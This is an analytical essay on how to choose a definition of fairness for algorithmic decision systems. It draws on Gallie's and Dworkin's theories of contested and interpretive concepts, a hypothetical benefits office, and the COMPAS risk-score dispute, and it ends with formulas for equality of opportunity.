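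The two orders also differ when circumstances change. Suppose the office starts to suspend payments during investigations, and investigations of large families take longest. Engineers told to make the system fair would have to address this, but engineers told to equalise false positive rates would not, because the rates stay the same.

Dworkin argued that people who are told to follow a concept cannot simply do as they like, because they must meet a standard and may fall short of it. But the director has no test for whether the team has met it, and a team that finds the question too hard may simply report whichever metric its software calculates. By contrast, an auditor who knows the true outcomes can check false positive rates in an afternoon. It is probably best to tell the team both to be fair and to meet a specific metric, and to make clear which instruction comes first. The metric is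 then the office's current theory of how to be fair, and the office should replace it if it proves to be a bad one. The parent in Dworkin's example treats their own views of fairness the same way.

Marmor (2013) argues in *Meaning and Belief in Constitutional Interpretation* that we may not be able to tell from the words alone which kind of instruction someone has given. In an example he takes from the philosopher John Perry, a university department resolves to hire people for their "philosophical talent" at a time when all its members take this to mean logical rigour. Years later, its members care less about logic. Perry thinks they still follow the resolution if they apply their own honest view of talent. Marmor thinks that depends on what the people who passed it took for granted. He cites an 1893 case about a US tax on imported vegetables, in which the Supreme Court accepted that tomatoes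 are scientifically a fruit but ruled that they should be taxed as vegetables because people ordinarily think of them that way.

"Make it fair" can therefore specify a particular conception of fairness, depending on the context. If the director says it after an hour-long meeting only about false positive rates, the engineers have good reason to think she means those rates. Marmor concludes that linguistic arguments cannot settle how to read a constitution, and that the real dispute is about what constitutions are for. The engineers have an easier problem, because they can ask the director what she meant.

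### From contested concepts to interpretive ones

Dworkin wrote that philosophers had already distinguished concepts from conceptions but that lawyers had yet to appreciate the distinction. Legal Theory Lexicon's *Concepts and Conceptions* (2004) traces it to Gallie, who mentioned his teams' different "conceptions" of how to play but did not develop the idea. Neština's *Pojem verzus koncepcia spravodlivosti v analytickej filozofii práva* (2022), a Slovak paper on the concept and conceptions of justice, traces it to John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971) and points out that Dworkin's version is different. Rawls identified the concept of justice by the role that rival sets of principles share, which is to assign basic rights and duties and to settle how people should divide the benefits and burdens of co-operation. Dworkin identified a concept by the cases people agree it covers. A ministry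 and a claimants' group might share a concept in Rawls's sense, because both want a rule for distributing the burden of investigations, but agree on too few cases to share one in Dworkin's.

In "Hard Cases" (1975), Dworkin imagined a chess tournament in which the referee must declare a game forfeit if one player unreasonably annoys the other. The grandmaster Mikhail Tal keeps smiling at Bobby Fischer, and Fischer loses his nerve. The rules don't define "unreasonably", so the referee has to work out what sort of game chess is. Everyone agrees that it is a game of intellect, but that leaves open whether intellect includes a talent for intimidation, as it does in poker, or excludes it, as in mathematics.

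Dworkin used the term "contested concept" for an idea that people share but understand differently. He cited Gallie's paper but left out the word "essentially". Ehrenberg (2011), in *Law Is Not (Best Considered) an Essentially Contested Concept*, notes that Dworkin did not distinguish here between concepts that people are bound to dispute and those they merely happen to dispute. Dworkin also departed from Gallie's conclusion, since he thought the referee could get the answer right.

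*Law's Empire* (1986) addresses a common argument that such disputes must rest on confusion. According to this argument, people can disagree about something only if they mean the same thing by the word for it, which requires them to follow the same criteria for using the word. Two people with different criteria for "fair" must then be arguing about a borderline case or about different things. Dworkin called this mistake the semantic sting. An engineer who refuses to discuss whether software is fair until everyone has accepted a definition is making the same mistake.

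His counterexample was a New York case from 1889. Elmer Palmer had poisoned his grandfather, whose will left him most of the property, and the judges had to decide whether Elmer could inherit. They agreed about the facts and about the wording of the statute on wills, which contained no exception for murderers, but they disagreed about what the law was. The majority and the dissenters seem to have been disagreeing about the same subject, and not just about borderline uses of the word "law".

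Dworkin argued instead that law is an interpretive concept, which people apply by asking which principles best justify the practice in which they use it. He divided this interpretation into three stages. People first identify roughly what belongs to the practice. In the benefits office, this might include using the same cut-off for everyone and ignoring surnames. They then look for a justification that fits most of these habits and shows why they are worth having. Finally, they use the justification to correct the practice. If the best reason for a single cut-off is that it protects blameless people equally, and the office finds that the cut-off doesn't do this, it has a reason to change it.

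On this account, the disputants instead have to agree on an abstract interpretation. In *Law's Empire*, that shared interpretation is the concept, and conceptions are rival ways of filling it in. In Dworkin's example, everyone in an imaginary community agrees that courtesy is a matter of showing respect, but people differ over what respect requires. They also agree on examples of courtesy, but a good enough interpretation can overturn any of these. So the staff of the benefits office could eventually decide that a practice they had all considered fair was not.

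*Law's Empire* also uses "fairness" in a narrower sense, for the right distribution of political power, and "justice" for the right content of decisions. In these terms, the argument about false positive rates is about justice, and an argument about whether claimants should have a vote on the metric is about fairness. The broader sense of "fairness" from 1972 is the relevant one for algorithmic fairness.

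In *Justice for Hedgehogs* (2011), Dworkin extended his account of interpretation to moral concepts in general. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he contrasted interpretive concepts with criterial ones, such as the concept of a triangle or a book, whose defining properties provide a decisive test. A fairness metric is criterial, since people who disagree about whether the software has equal false positive rates can count the files. Counting cannot settle whether the software is fair, and Dworkin thought that anyone who defines fairness is already taking a moral position on what is valuable in it. On his view, then, an engineer cannot choose a definition of fairness on purely technical grounds.

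### The right-answer thesis

Dworkin is best known for arguing that even hard legal cases usually have a right answer. He thought that when no settled rule decides a case, one side still has a right to win, and the judge must try to discover which. He imagined a judge called Hercules with superhuman skill and patience. To decide a case about affirmative action, Hercules would look for the conception of equality that best fits and justifies American constitutional law. Dworkin admitted that real judges have no mechanical procedure for finding the answer and that reasonable lawyers will disagree about it, but he denied that their disagreement shows there is no answer.

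Dworkin defended a similar view of morality. Someone who says that torture is wrong means that it really is wrong, and only moral arguments can show otherwise. Some philosophers try to deny this without making a moral argument, for instance by claiming that the world contains no moral facts. Dworkin replied that this denial is itself a moral claim. On his view, an analyst who says that there is no truth about which metric is fair would also be taking a side, because she implies that no claimant could have a justified complaint about the office's choice. She needs an argument for that.

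Dworkin also believed values support each other when people understand them properly. A woman who has to tell a colleague what she thinks of his book may feel torn between honesty and kindness. Dworkin thought the two don't conflict until she has decided what each means in this case, and that she should look for a kind way of being honest.

No interpretation of fairness can change the arithmetic of the impossibility theorems, but this view affects what follows from them. If the best conception of fairness requires only equal protection for the blameless, an office that sacrifices predictive parity has given up something useful but has not been unfair to anyone. The reviewer of *Justice for Hedgehogs* warns that people may remove conflicts between values by describing each value in whatever way produces harmony. For example, an office whose software satisfies predictive parity could announce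 that fairness, properly understood, is predictive parity. Dworkin would require the office to connect that claim with the cases everyone agrees on, but this is a safeguard only if someone outside the office checks the connection.

### What Gallie and Dworkin imply for choosing a metric

Gallie held that no general principle can decide which use of an essentially contested concept is best. Dworkin held that one conception can be better than the others, and that people who disagree must argue for their own. Both thought the disputes are genuine and that neither side can expect to prove its view.

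Ehrenberg uses a distinction from the philosopher Christine Swanton to show where they differ. "Essentially contested" can mean that no conception is the best, or that nobody ever has enough warrant to believe that a particular conception is the best. Dworkin rejected the first claim. Ehrenberg suggests that Dworkin could accept the second if "warrant" means a justification from outside all the conceptions, because he thought no one could stand outside them.

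Dworkin's own terms obscure the difference between interpretive and essentially contested concepts. The Legal Theory Lexicon reports that equality is not an essentially contested concept for him, since people may dispute an interpretive concept forever but do not have to. Yet Ehrenberg quotes him in 2002 describing law as an "interpretive (or essentially contested)" concept, as if the two were the same. The Lexicon's version fits his argument better, because if he had accepted everything Gallie meant by "essentially contested," he would have had to give up the idea that one conception is best.

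Suppose the heads of two benefits offices with identical figures choose different metrics. For Gallie, both choices may be rational given what each head already valued, whereas for Dworkin at least one head has probably made a mistake, even if nobody can prove which. Gallie saw that his view raised a problem, but he left readers to guess his answer to it. People usually think that a duty must hold for anyone in a similar situation. If a person's allegiance to one idea of social justice counts as part of the situation, this requirement becomes trivial. If it doesn't count, people cannot use the requirement for many of the most important questions.

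Someone who follows Gallie will expect criticism of her choice of metric, however well she makes it, and will treat the choice as provisional. Gallie thought new circumstances could always reveal "hitherto latent virtues" in a rival. A metric that seemed pointless when a caseworker read every flagged file may matter a lot once letters go out automatically.

On Dworkin's view, she has to do more before she chooses. She has to say which idea of fairness the metric expresses, show that this idea explains the agreed cases, and answer the best argument for the alternative. She can't excuse herself by saying that reasonable people disagree, because the office will act on one view and some claimants will be worse off as a result. She may also discover later that she was wrong, and that the office owes something to the people it treated unfairly in the meantime. It is hard to see how Gallie could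 account for that obligation, since no one in the contests he describes ever conclusively refutes a rival.

The right-answer thesis leaves open who should decide. In his essay for The New York Review of Books, Dworkin separated two reasons why a judge might leave a moral question to the legislature. A sceptical judge thinks people have no moral rights against the majority, while a deferential judge thinks they do have such rights but that the legislature should decide what they are. An engineering team could similarly believe that one metric is fairest and still leave the decision to a minister, but it would need a reason to trust the minister's judgement or accept his or her authority.

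### Whether the disputants share a concept

Dworkin's theory requires people to share a concept while disagreeing deeply about what it applies to. Marmor finds this puzzling and asks what two people are both talking about if they understand justice very differently. He considers two models that might provide an answer.

The first comes from the philosopher Hilary Putnam's account of words like "water" and "gold". People had false theories of water for centuries, but they still meant the same stuff, because they used the word for whatever water really is. Perhaps people likewise use "fair" for whatever is really fair. Marmor objects that one conception would then be true and any incompatible one false, so reasonable disagreement about fairness would be no more possible than about the chemical composition of water.

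This objection seems too quick. Marmor himself grants that people could rationally disagree about the composition of water before anyone had discovered it. A question can have one right answer and still divide reasonable people if the evidence is hard to weigh. The comparison is imperfect because moral philosophers, unlike chemists, have no experiments that could end their dispute. Dworkin would say that moral argument doesn't need them, and anyone who finds that reply unsatisfying has a reason to prefer Gallie's account.

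Gallie's own account is the second model, in which people give different weights to the parts of a complex concept. Marmor thinks this model fails to explain why their conceptions compete. A big city may have better theatres and a small town shorter commutes. If these advantages can't be compared on a common scale, the sensible response to someone with the opposite preference is indifference. Marmor suggests that competition starts when an institution has to declare a winner. Under that pressure, people may convince themselves that their conception is superior when their preference for it is partly a matter of taste.

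This could easily happen in the benefits office, which can adopt only one rule for flagging files. To check, one could ask the supporters of each metric whether they would mind if an office in another country chose the other one. Those who think the claimants there would suffer an injustice have a conception of fairness in Dworkin's sense, while those who would not mind may only have a preference.

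Marmor's own explanation is that "fair" is an extreme case of polysemy, in which one word has several related senses, like "open" in "open door" and "open-minded". He gives four examples of things that people call unfair:

- a father buys a shirt for one daughter and not the other;
- the richest people in the country pay low rates of income tax;
- a court convicts a man of something he did not do;
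- bad weather is about to ruin a trip that a couple has planned for a long time.

He takes these complaints to be about equal treatment, redistribution, truth and desert, and bad luck. Neština goes further and argues that legal theorists should drop the distinction between concept and conceptions and study polysemy instead, because the distinction may cause more disputes than it resolves.

Some arguments about algorithms do arise this way. If a claimant complains that she couldn't see the evidence against her, and an analyst replies that the error rates are equal, they are talking about different things and may both be right. But polysemy does not explain the dispute between rival metrics. Anyone can accept the complaints about both the shirt and the conviction, because they don't compete. Supporters of predictive parity and of equal false positive rates can state each other's formulas accurately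 and still disagree, because they have different views of what the office owes the same claimants in the same decision. Marmor's examples also have more in common than he suggests. Dworkin's description of unfairness covers the first three, since each is about who received a benefit, a burden or the blame, but it doesn't cover the weather, because the weather is nobody's fault.

Neština's proposal would not save the office much work either. He regards polysemy as only the starting point for interpretation, and holds that the correct reading of a law depends on further factors that are ultimately normative. An office that has listed every sense of "fair" still needs normative reasons to choose among them.

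Even so, some people who argue about fairness may not share a concept. Dworkin never said how many standard cases people must agree on to share one. They may also agree on a case for unrelated reasons. A manager might object to investigating people by surname only because it wastes investigators' time. By Dworkin's definition he does not share the concept, since he does not recognise the special moral defect, but his colleagues will learn this only if they ask for his reasons. And if a ministry and a claimants' group agree on hardly any cases, Dworkin's method gives them very little to argue from.

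### When the label is useful

Ehrenberg treats essential contestedness as a framework for understanding disputes, which people should use only when it helps. He thinks it is a mistake to ask whether a concept really is essentially contested. His main evidence is that writers often drop one or more of Gallie's seven conditions and still apply the label, which would make no sense if the conditions were a test that a concept either passes or fails. He also thinks the label fits justice better than democracy, and democracy better than government.

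Ehrenberg offers several questions for deciding when to call a concept essentially contested. Does the label make the history of the concept easier to understand? Does it account for gaps in a theory, or for the one-sidedness of rival theories? Would people understand the debate better if they split the concept up? Can someone study what is important about the concept without evaluating it as its users do? Ehrenberg concludes that the label does not help with the general concept of law, though it may help with the rule of law. He also thinks it does not suit the concept of government. People argue about what a just government is, which is a dispute about justice, but seldom about what a government is.

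The label is more useful for fairness, where it explains why each metric looks one-sided to the supporters of another and why no formula has ended the debate. But Ehrenberg recommends splitting a concept before calling it essentially contested, and doing so would settle some of the office's arguments. Its staff could separate the question of whether claimants may see the evidence from the question of how to balance the error rates. They may also find that an argument about what counts as a serious error is really about a badly drafted regulation. The label would then apply only to the remaining disputes.

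Ehrenberg and Dworkin disagree about whether anyone can analyse those remaining disputes without taking part in them. Dworkin wrote that a useful analysis of an interpretive concept "must join issue in the controversies it hopes to illuminate". Ehrenberg replies that a person can recognise someone else's value judgement without making one of the same kind. He is right about description, since an analyst can record that the ministry cares most about reliable flags and the claimants' group cares most about blameless people without preferring either. But she can't use that record to recommend anything without joining the argument, as Dworkin said.

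## Finding out what the parties disagree about

The first step in choosing a definition of fairness is to find out what the parties disagree about. Two people who both call a system unfair may have seen different figures, or they may be objecting to different parts of the system. An analyst who treats every dispute as a conflict between moral theories will waste time on those that checking the figures would settle.

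### Five sources of dispute

A dispute about whether a system is fair can have at least five sources, and a simple question helps to detect each.

| Source | Question that detects it | What can settle it |
|---|---|---|
| The facts | Would they still disagree if they accepted the same table of results? | Better data or a recount |
| The object judged | What does each of them call unfair: the score, the decision, or the whole institution? | Judging one object at a time |
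| Rival measures of one conception | Do they describe in the same words what fairness requires, but calculate different numbers? | Checking which number fits the description |
| Different ideas that share the word "fair" | Could each accept the other's complaint in full without giving anything up? | Using separate words |
| Rival conceptions | If the system passed one side's metric perfectly, would the other side still say it wronged someone? | Moral argument, or a decision by someone with authority |

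In the benefits office, the parties might disagree about the facts, such as how many files in group A are faulty, because the office learns this only for the files it opens. They are judging different objects if the ministry defends the software while the claimants' group is angry that investigations take three months. They share a conception of fairness but measure it differently if both want honest claimants to run equal risks, but one counts every flag and the other only those a caseworker acts on. A claimant who wants to see the evidence and an analyst who wants equal error rates mean different things by fairness, and the office can satisfy both.

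The question of whether the parties hold rival conceptions of fairness should come last, because that kind of dispute is the hardest to settle and people often mistake a disagreement about the figures for it. Most real disputes have several sources, so settling the easy ones first leaves less to resolve. The parties' own account of what they disagree about may be unreliable, because a company whose product is under attack will usually prefer to talk about statistical errors, and its critics will prefer to talk about values.

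### How three professions use the word

*This Thing Called Fairness* (Mulligan, Kroll and colleagues, 2019) compares how different professions talk about fairness. The team began the work after seeing researchers misunderstand each other at workshops on the subject.

Computer scientists usually treat fairness as a property of outputs. They define it for a particular problem, then prove or measure whether a method meets that definition. The fairness metrics are one example, and an older one is dividing a cake, where one person cuts and the other chooses so that neither prefers the other's slice.

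Lawyers use "fairness" to mean both protection from discrimination and due process. Due process means that a person facing an official decision can see the evidence, correct it and have a hearing.

Philosophers treat fairness as part of a theory of justice, which also has to explain what people owe each other and why. A philosopher may ask what justifies punishing or rewarding people at all before asking how evenly a system does it. Mulligan and colleagues add that many social scientists regard race as a product of social practices, and so object to treating it as one more column in a dataset.

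People also mean different things by "algorithm". The computer scientist Donald Knuth defined it as a finite procedure of precisely specified steps. The communications scholar Christian Sandvig uses it for the overall process, including what people decide the computer should do. So an engineer and a sociologist who disagree about whether "the algorithm" is unfair may be judging different things.

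A person's job is only a rough guide to what she means. American judges share a legal vocabulary, but they have disagreed about whether equal protection permits a law school to consider race in admissions. People from different professions are more likely to misunderstand each other over a shared word, while people in the same profession are more likely to hold rival conceptions of the same concept.

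### The fairness analytic

Mulligan and colleagues drew up a set of questions to reveal such differences. They call it a fairness analytic, and it has six dimensions.

| Dimension | What people have to specify | A possible answer in the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | What fairness is for, what justifies it, what it contrasts with, and an example | It spares honest people from suspicion |
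| Relationship to society | How it relates to justice, whose viewpoint counts, and where the system's boundary lies | The claimant's viewpoint; the software and the investigators together |
| Unfairness | Which act violates it, who commits the act, and what harm follows | The office opens a needless investigation, which delays payment |
| Protection | What fairness should deliver, to whom, and which groups to compare | Equal risk for blameless claimants in A and B |
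| Provision | Who must be fair, by what means, and who carries it out | The office, through a rule on cut-offs that engineers implement |
| Context | The setting, how widely the rule applies, and when to measure | Benefit claims, under one rule for all, measured after appeals |

The paper's "example" in the first row, "one person, one vote", is an illustration, not an exemplar in Gallie's sense.

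The ministry and the claimants' group could each fill in the last column separately and then compare answers. Mulligan and colleagues think the analytic is most useful early in a project, and one of them hoped to use it in pilot studies of risk scores in 16 Californian counties. They demonstrated it on a past dispute, so they have shown that its questions can organise a disagreement in hindsight, which is easier than preventing one. The analytic lists differences without indicating how to resolve them. If the two columns differ about the system's boundary, the parties are judging different objects and can assess each one separately. But they may hold rival conceptions of fairness if they differ about what it should deliver, and comparing columns will not settle that disagreement.

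### The COMPAS dispute

Mulligan and colleagues examined a dispute over COMPAS, a risk score sold by the American company Northpointe, now called equivant. COMPAS gives a defendant a score from 1 to 10 based on more than 100 factors, including age and criminal record but not race. Broward County, Florida, used it mainly to decide whom to release before trial.

In May 2016, the news organisation ProPublica published *Machine Bias*, an investigation of the score. It compared two people arrested for petty theft. Borden, who is Black, scored 8, and Prater, who is white, scored 3. Borden had no new charges afterwards, while Prater was serving eight years for breaking into a warehouse.

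Two cases prove little, so the reporters also obtained the scores of thousands of defendants and followed them for two years. They counted a new arrest as reoffending, and they counted a medium or high score (5 or more) as "higher risk". ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* gives the results for 7,214 people, most of them Black or white:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
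|---|---|---|
| Re-arrested, higher risk | 1,369 | 505 |
| Re-arrested, low risk | 532 | 461 |
| Not re-arrested, higher risk | 805 | 349 |
| Not re-arrested, low risk | 990 | 1,139 |
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

Among people with no new arrest, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have had a higher-risk score. Among those arrested again, white defendants were far more likely to have had a low score. ProPublica also reported that Black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants of the same age and sex, with similar records and the same outcome, to get a higher score.

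Northpointe replied that a higher-risk score was about equally reliable for both groups, which is predictive parity. It called the gap in errors "a natural consequence of using unbiased scoring rules" for groups whose scores are distributed differently. It also said the error figures were of "no practical use" to people working in criminal justice, presumably because a judge doesn't know in advance who will reoffend. Equivant's *Response to ProPublica* still describes the finding of racial bias as a false conclusion drawn from statistical errors.

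ProPublica answered that the score looks different to the people it misclassifies. The statistician Andrew Gelman told the reporters that a system could be unbiased from the sentencer's perspective and biased from a defendant's. The law professor Danielle Citron appealed to due process, which she said is meant to prevent false accusations.

By the end of the year, four research teams had independently shown that no score could satisfy both sides when the groups' re-arrest rates differed. ProPublica's *Bias in Criminal Risk Scores Is Mathematically Inevitable, Researchers Say* reported that Northpointe had no comment and that Broward County had not changed how it used the scores.

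### Diagnosing the dispute

Northpointe and ProPublica disagreed partly about facts, and recounts settled much of that disagreement. Northpointe complained that combining medium and high scores had inflated the false positive rate. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* recalculated with high scores only and found a wider gap. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were three times as likely as white defendants to be rated high risk. The response also conceded that four of 10,985 records contained an error, which didn't affect the results.

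*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) later found a larger mistake. The dataset contained too many reoffenders, which raised the two-year re-arrest rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting this lowers the positive predictive values but barely changes the error rates, so ProPublica's main finding still stands.

Confusion about denominators did more harm. In its reply to the company, ProPublica wrote that 45% of Black defendants classed as higher risk were misclassified, against 23% of white ones. Those figures are actually the shares of defendants with no new arrest who had higher-risk scores. Among defendants with higher-risk scores, 37% of Black defendants and 41% of white defendants had no new arrest, so the misclassification rate was higher for white defendants. The December article stated that white defendants with low scores were far more likely to face new charges than Black defendants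 with low scores, but the original table shows rates of 29% for white defendants and 35% for Black defendants.

We can use the same table to check Northpointe's claim that the gap in errors was a natural consequence of its scoring rules. Suppose COMPAS had met the company's standard exactly, so that Black and white defendants reoffended at the same rate within both the low-risk and higher-risk categories, and the base rates had stayed as they were. The false positive rates would then have been about 51% for Black defendants and 16% for white defendants, a wider gap than the one ProPublica found.

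The object both sides judged was the score, but detention is what harms a defendant. Mulligan and colleagues point out that legislatures adopted risk scores because they distrusted judges, so the relevant comparison for a legislator is between a court with the score and a court without it. They also cite the sociologist Angèle Christin, who found that some probation officers adjusted the inputs until they got the score they thought a defendant deserved. Where that happens, the score's error rates are a poor guide to who goes to jail. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2016), in *A computer program used for bail and sentencing decisions was labeled biased*, suggested replacing money bail with something like electronic monitoring, which would make a wrong score less harmful without requiring anyone to agree on a metric first.

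Both sides also used re-arrest, a doubtful measure, as a stand-in for crime. If the police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, a score that predicts arrests equally well for both groups will overstate the danger from Black defendants. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, conclude that re-arrest data magnify racial disparities. They argue that a fairness constraint can make a score worse at predicting arrests without making it worse at predicting crime. They say they know of no evidence that Black people commit crimes at a significantly higher rate.

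The direction of the error is less clear than this suggests, at least for violent crime. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) studied about 3.5 million violent incidents recorded by police in 16 American states. For murder and rape, police arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates. For robbery and assault, they generally arrested white offenders more often, largely because police forces that dealt with more Black offenders made fewer arrests. These forces may put less effort into crimes with Black victims, or Black residents may have less reason to trust them and co-operate. The paper also notes that victims' reports of violent offenders' race roughly match the arrest figures, but it cites ample evidence that minorities face a higher risk of arrest for drug and traffic offences. A general score like the one in ProPublica's table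 covers all these offences, so re-arrest may exaggerate some people's offending and understate others'.

The parties also used the word "bias" to mean different things. *The Flawed Foundations of Fair Machine Learning* (Poe and El Mestari, 2023) distinguishes bias in the statistician's sense, a departure from the true value of a quantity, from bias as a departure from similarity between groups. Northpointe's phrase "unbiased scoring rules" fits the first sense, while ProPublica's complaint is close to the second. Citron's appeal to due process raised a different issue, which is that defendants cannot check Northpointe's formula because the company keeps it secret.

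*Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) describes the dispute as a disagreement about which standard of fairness applies. This is more accurate than the conclusion in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) that both sides were right because they were measuring different things. Both sides were right about their figures, but the dispute continued even after everyone had separate names for predictive parity and equal error rates, so the difference in measures does not fully explain it.

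According to ProPublica, Chouldechova changed how the scores were interpreted so that they were wrong equally often about both groups. The higher-risk label then proved correct for 69% of the Black defendants who received it and 59% of the white ones. Her change in effect requires stronger evidence before treating a Black defendant as dangerous. Corbett-Davies and colleagues thought giving equally risky people different scores would violate equal treatment. Nathan Srebro, who helped to define equalised odds, objected that without equal error rates one group ends up "paying the price for the uncertainty". Each side could accept every number in the table and still think the other's system wronged somebody.

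### Values in mathematical dress

Jacobs and Wallach (2021), in *Measurement and Fairness*, argue that disputes over metrics are generally of this last kind. They borrow a distinction from the social sciences between a construct, an idea that nobody can observe directly, and its operationalisation, the procedure for measuring it. Risk of reoffending and fairness are both constructs. People who choose different metrics may agree about the construct and disagree about how to measure it, or they may understand the construct differently. In the second case they disagree about values, and Jacobs and Wallach object that mathematical language hides this from the people the system affects.

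They offer several tests of whether a measure fits its idea. The test of reliability is whether it gives the same result twice when nothing has changed. One New York teacher scored 6 out of 100 for effectiveness in one year and 96 the next, which says more about the score than about the teaching. They then describe seven kinds of validity. Suppose the benefits office uses the gap in false positive rates to measure how equally it protects honest claimants:

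- Face validity: the results look plausible. A gap of zero would be suspicious in an office that openly targeted one group.
- Content validity: the measure covers the whole idea and nothing else. This one ignores how long investigations last.
- Convergent validity: it agrees with other measures of the same idea that people have already tested, such as a careful audit of closed cases.
- Discriminant validity: it does not pick up some other idea by mistake. American health programmes that used the cost of patients' care to measure their needs were partly measuring their access to doctors.
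- Predictive validity: it predicts related things that are not part of it, such as which group has more payments wrongly delayed.
- Hypothesis validity: it supports claims that people have good reason to believe, for example that treatment became more equal after the office dropped a discriminatory rule.
- Consequential validity: using it has acceptable effects. If managers earn bonuses for a small gap, they may open pointless investigations in group B.

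Most of these tests can show that a number measures a given conception badly, but none can show which conception to adopt. Content validity, for example, depends on what the office thinks protection includes. Judging consequential validity requires people to decide what sort of world they want, so parties with rival conceptions may reach opposite conclusions about the same measure.

Jacobs and Wallach are right about the core of the COMPAS dispute, but the metric a person prefers does not always reveal her values. Someone might demand equal false positive rates only because she thinks the police arrest innocent Black people. She may agree with Northpointe that equally dangerous people should get equal scores, but deny that re-arrest measures danger. Better data on offending could change her mind, so it would be a mistake to treat her objection as a difference of values. Asking people what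 evidence would make them change metric is a good way to tell whether they disagree about values or about facts.

Jacobs and Wallach also call fairness "essentially contested" and cite Gallie, but they mean less by it than he did. They call a construct essentially contested if it has several understandings that depend on context and sometimes conflict. They do not mention his requirements that the concept give credit for something valuable, that the rivals share an exemplar, or that their competition do some good. By their definition even height might qualify, since they observe that standing height matters for some purposes and sitting height for others. This looser sense is enough to support their advice to state which understanding of fairness a number is supposed to measure, but it gives no reason to think that the dispute will never end.

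### The same steps for generative AI

A system that writes text or draws pictures has no obvious false positives, so people have to decide what to count before they can compare groups. Truong, Zimmermann and Heidari (2025), in *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI*, use four steps that earlier researchers had taken from the social sciences: naming the broad concern, defining it explicitly, designing a procedure for scoring outputs, and applying it to data. Truong and colleagues find that test designers often skip the definition. Some designers, for instance, count how often a system pairs "engineer" with "his" without saying who is worse off when it does.

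Their own definition has three parts: a benefit or harm b, the morally arbitrary factors s that should make no difference to it, and the morally decisive factors d that may. A system is fair in their sense if

F(b | s, d) = F(b | s′, d)

where F is the distribution of the benefit or harm, and s and s′ are any two groups. In other words, people who are alike in the decisive factors have the same prospects whichever group they belong to.

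Suppose an employer uses a chatbot to write references. The benefit might be how strongly a letter recommends someone, the arbitrary factor might be sex, and the decisive factor might be the person's work record. Two critics of the chatbot can now find out what they disagree about. One may care about how it portrays women in general, and so have a different harm in mind. The other may object only to using the work record, because managers gave men the better projects. The framework does not resolve such disagreements, as Truong and colleagues acknowledge, but it would at least stop the two critics from arguing about how to count pronouns.

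### Whether conflicting metrics show a contested concept

Mulligan and colleagues mention the conflict between metrics and the contested nature of fairness together, and take both to show that no design choice is neutral. Connecting the two makes some sense. When base rates are equal, a supporter of predictive parity and a supporter of equal error rates may accept the same software and never discover that they disagree. Once the metrics conflict, they have to say which matters more. The COMPAS dispute also continued after researchers proved that both demands could not be met, which would be unlikely if the parties were merely confused.

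Metrics can conflict even when nobody disagrees about what matters, just as making a bridge lighter can make it weaker. Voting theorists have proved many similar results about desirable properties that no voting system can combine, and these would hold even if everyone ranked the properties in the same order. The conflict might also mean that one of the metrics is a bad measure. Bothmann, Peters and Bischl (2022), in *What Is Fairness?*, quote a critic who holds that equal false positive rates do not track anything about fairness. If the critic is right, the conflict between equal false positive rates and predictive parity is not a contest over fairness, because one of the two metrics does not measure it.

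The second argument is logically stronger, since metrics can conflict even when people agree on what fairness is. The evidence that people disagree about fairness itself is how they respond to the conflict. Northpointe treated the false positives as irrelevant. ProPublica granted that a group with more re-arrests would have more people classed as higher risk, but still objected to the burden on those wrongly classified. If they had shared one conception of fairness, they would more likely have looked for a compromise. This shows a real disagreement about fairness in 2016, but a single dispute cannot show that such disagreements are endless, as Gallie thought they were.

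Poe and El Mestari argue that research on fair machine learning contains only one conception of fairness, that groups should have similar outcomes where this helps the less privileged. They don't count individual fairness as a separate conception because it has no content until someone defines which people are similar. They have a point about individual fairness, as Dwork and colleagues partly admitted. But their description fits demographic parity much better than the other group metrics. Software with equal error rates will still flag more people in the group with more faulty files, and Northpointe used predictive parity to defend a difference in outcomes.

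Bothmann and colleagues find a single idea at a deeper level, in Aristotle's principle that one should treat equals equally and unequals unequally. They write it as

t = s(w)

where t is how a person is treated, w is her "worthiness" for the purpose at hand, and s is a rule under which treatment never moves in the opposite direction to worthiness. For taxes, w might be income. For release before trial, it might combine the type of crime with the risk of reoffending. They also hold that a predictive model cannot be unfair by itself, because only actions towards people are fair or unfair, though a model that misjudges individuals can lead to unfair actions.

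Bothmann and colleagues argue that people have to answer three moral questions: what makes someone worthy, which attributes the law or society protects, and how treatment should depend on worthiness. When there are protected attributes, their proposal is to judge people as they would be in an imaginary world where those attributes had no effects. If ethnicity affects a defendant's schooling, and schooling affects his risk of arrest, that part of the risk would not count against him. The groups' base rates might be much closer in such a world, and the metrics would then conflict less. But someone would have to estimate the effects of ethnicity, and people disagree about those too.

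The principle of treating equals equally does not cover everything people mean by fairness. If the benefits office hides the evidence from every claimant, it treats equals equally, but each claimant can still complain that this is unfair. The principle works better for the dispute over error rates, because both sides could accept it. Northpointe could say that defendants with the same risk are equals, and ProPublica could say that defendants who will not reoffend are equals, whatever their risk looked like beforehand. In Dworkin's terms, they would share a concept and hold different conceptions of it. The principle therefore doesn't settle which metric to use until someone says what makes two people equal.

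## From a view of equality or desert to a metric

What makes two people equal is a moral question. Once someone has answered it, they can choose a metric mostly by substituting their answer into a formula. In *Fairness in Machine Learning*, Binns (2017) describes "fairness" as a placeholder for several ideas about equality with different implications. In *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML through Economic Models*, Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues (2018) show how to derive the common group metrics from a single formula by putting different ideas of equality into it.

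### One formula, several metrics

Economists who study equality of opportunity divide the facts about a person into those that may justify her doing better or worse than others, such as how hard she works, and those that may not, such as how rich her parents are. People who are equal in the facts that count should have the same prospects, whatever group they belong to:

P(U = u | J = j, G = A) = P(U = u | J = j, G = B), for every j and u

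U is the benefit or burden at stake, J is whatever justifies a difference in it, and G is the group. Two people with the same J may still fare differently, because no real procedure is perfect, but these differences must not disadvantage one group more often than the other. This principle is called fair equality of chances. Truong and colleagues proposed the same formula, with different letters, as a definition of fairness for generative AI.

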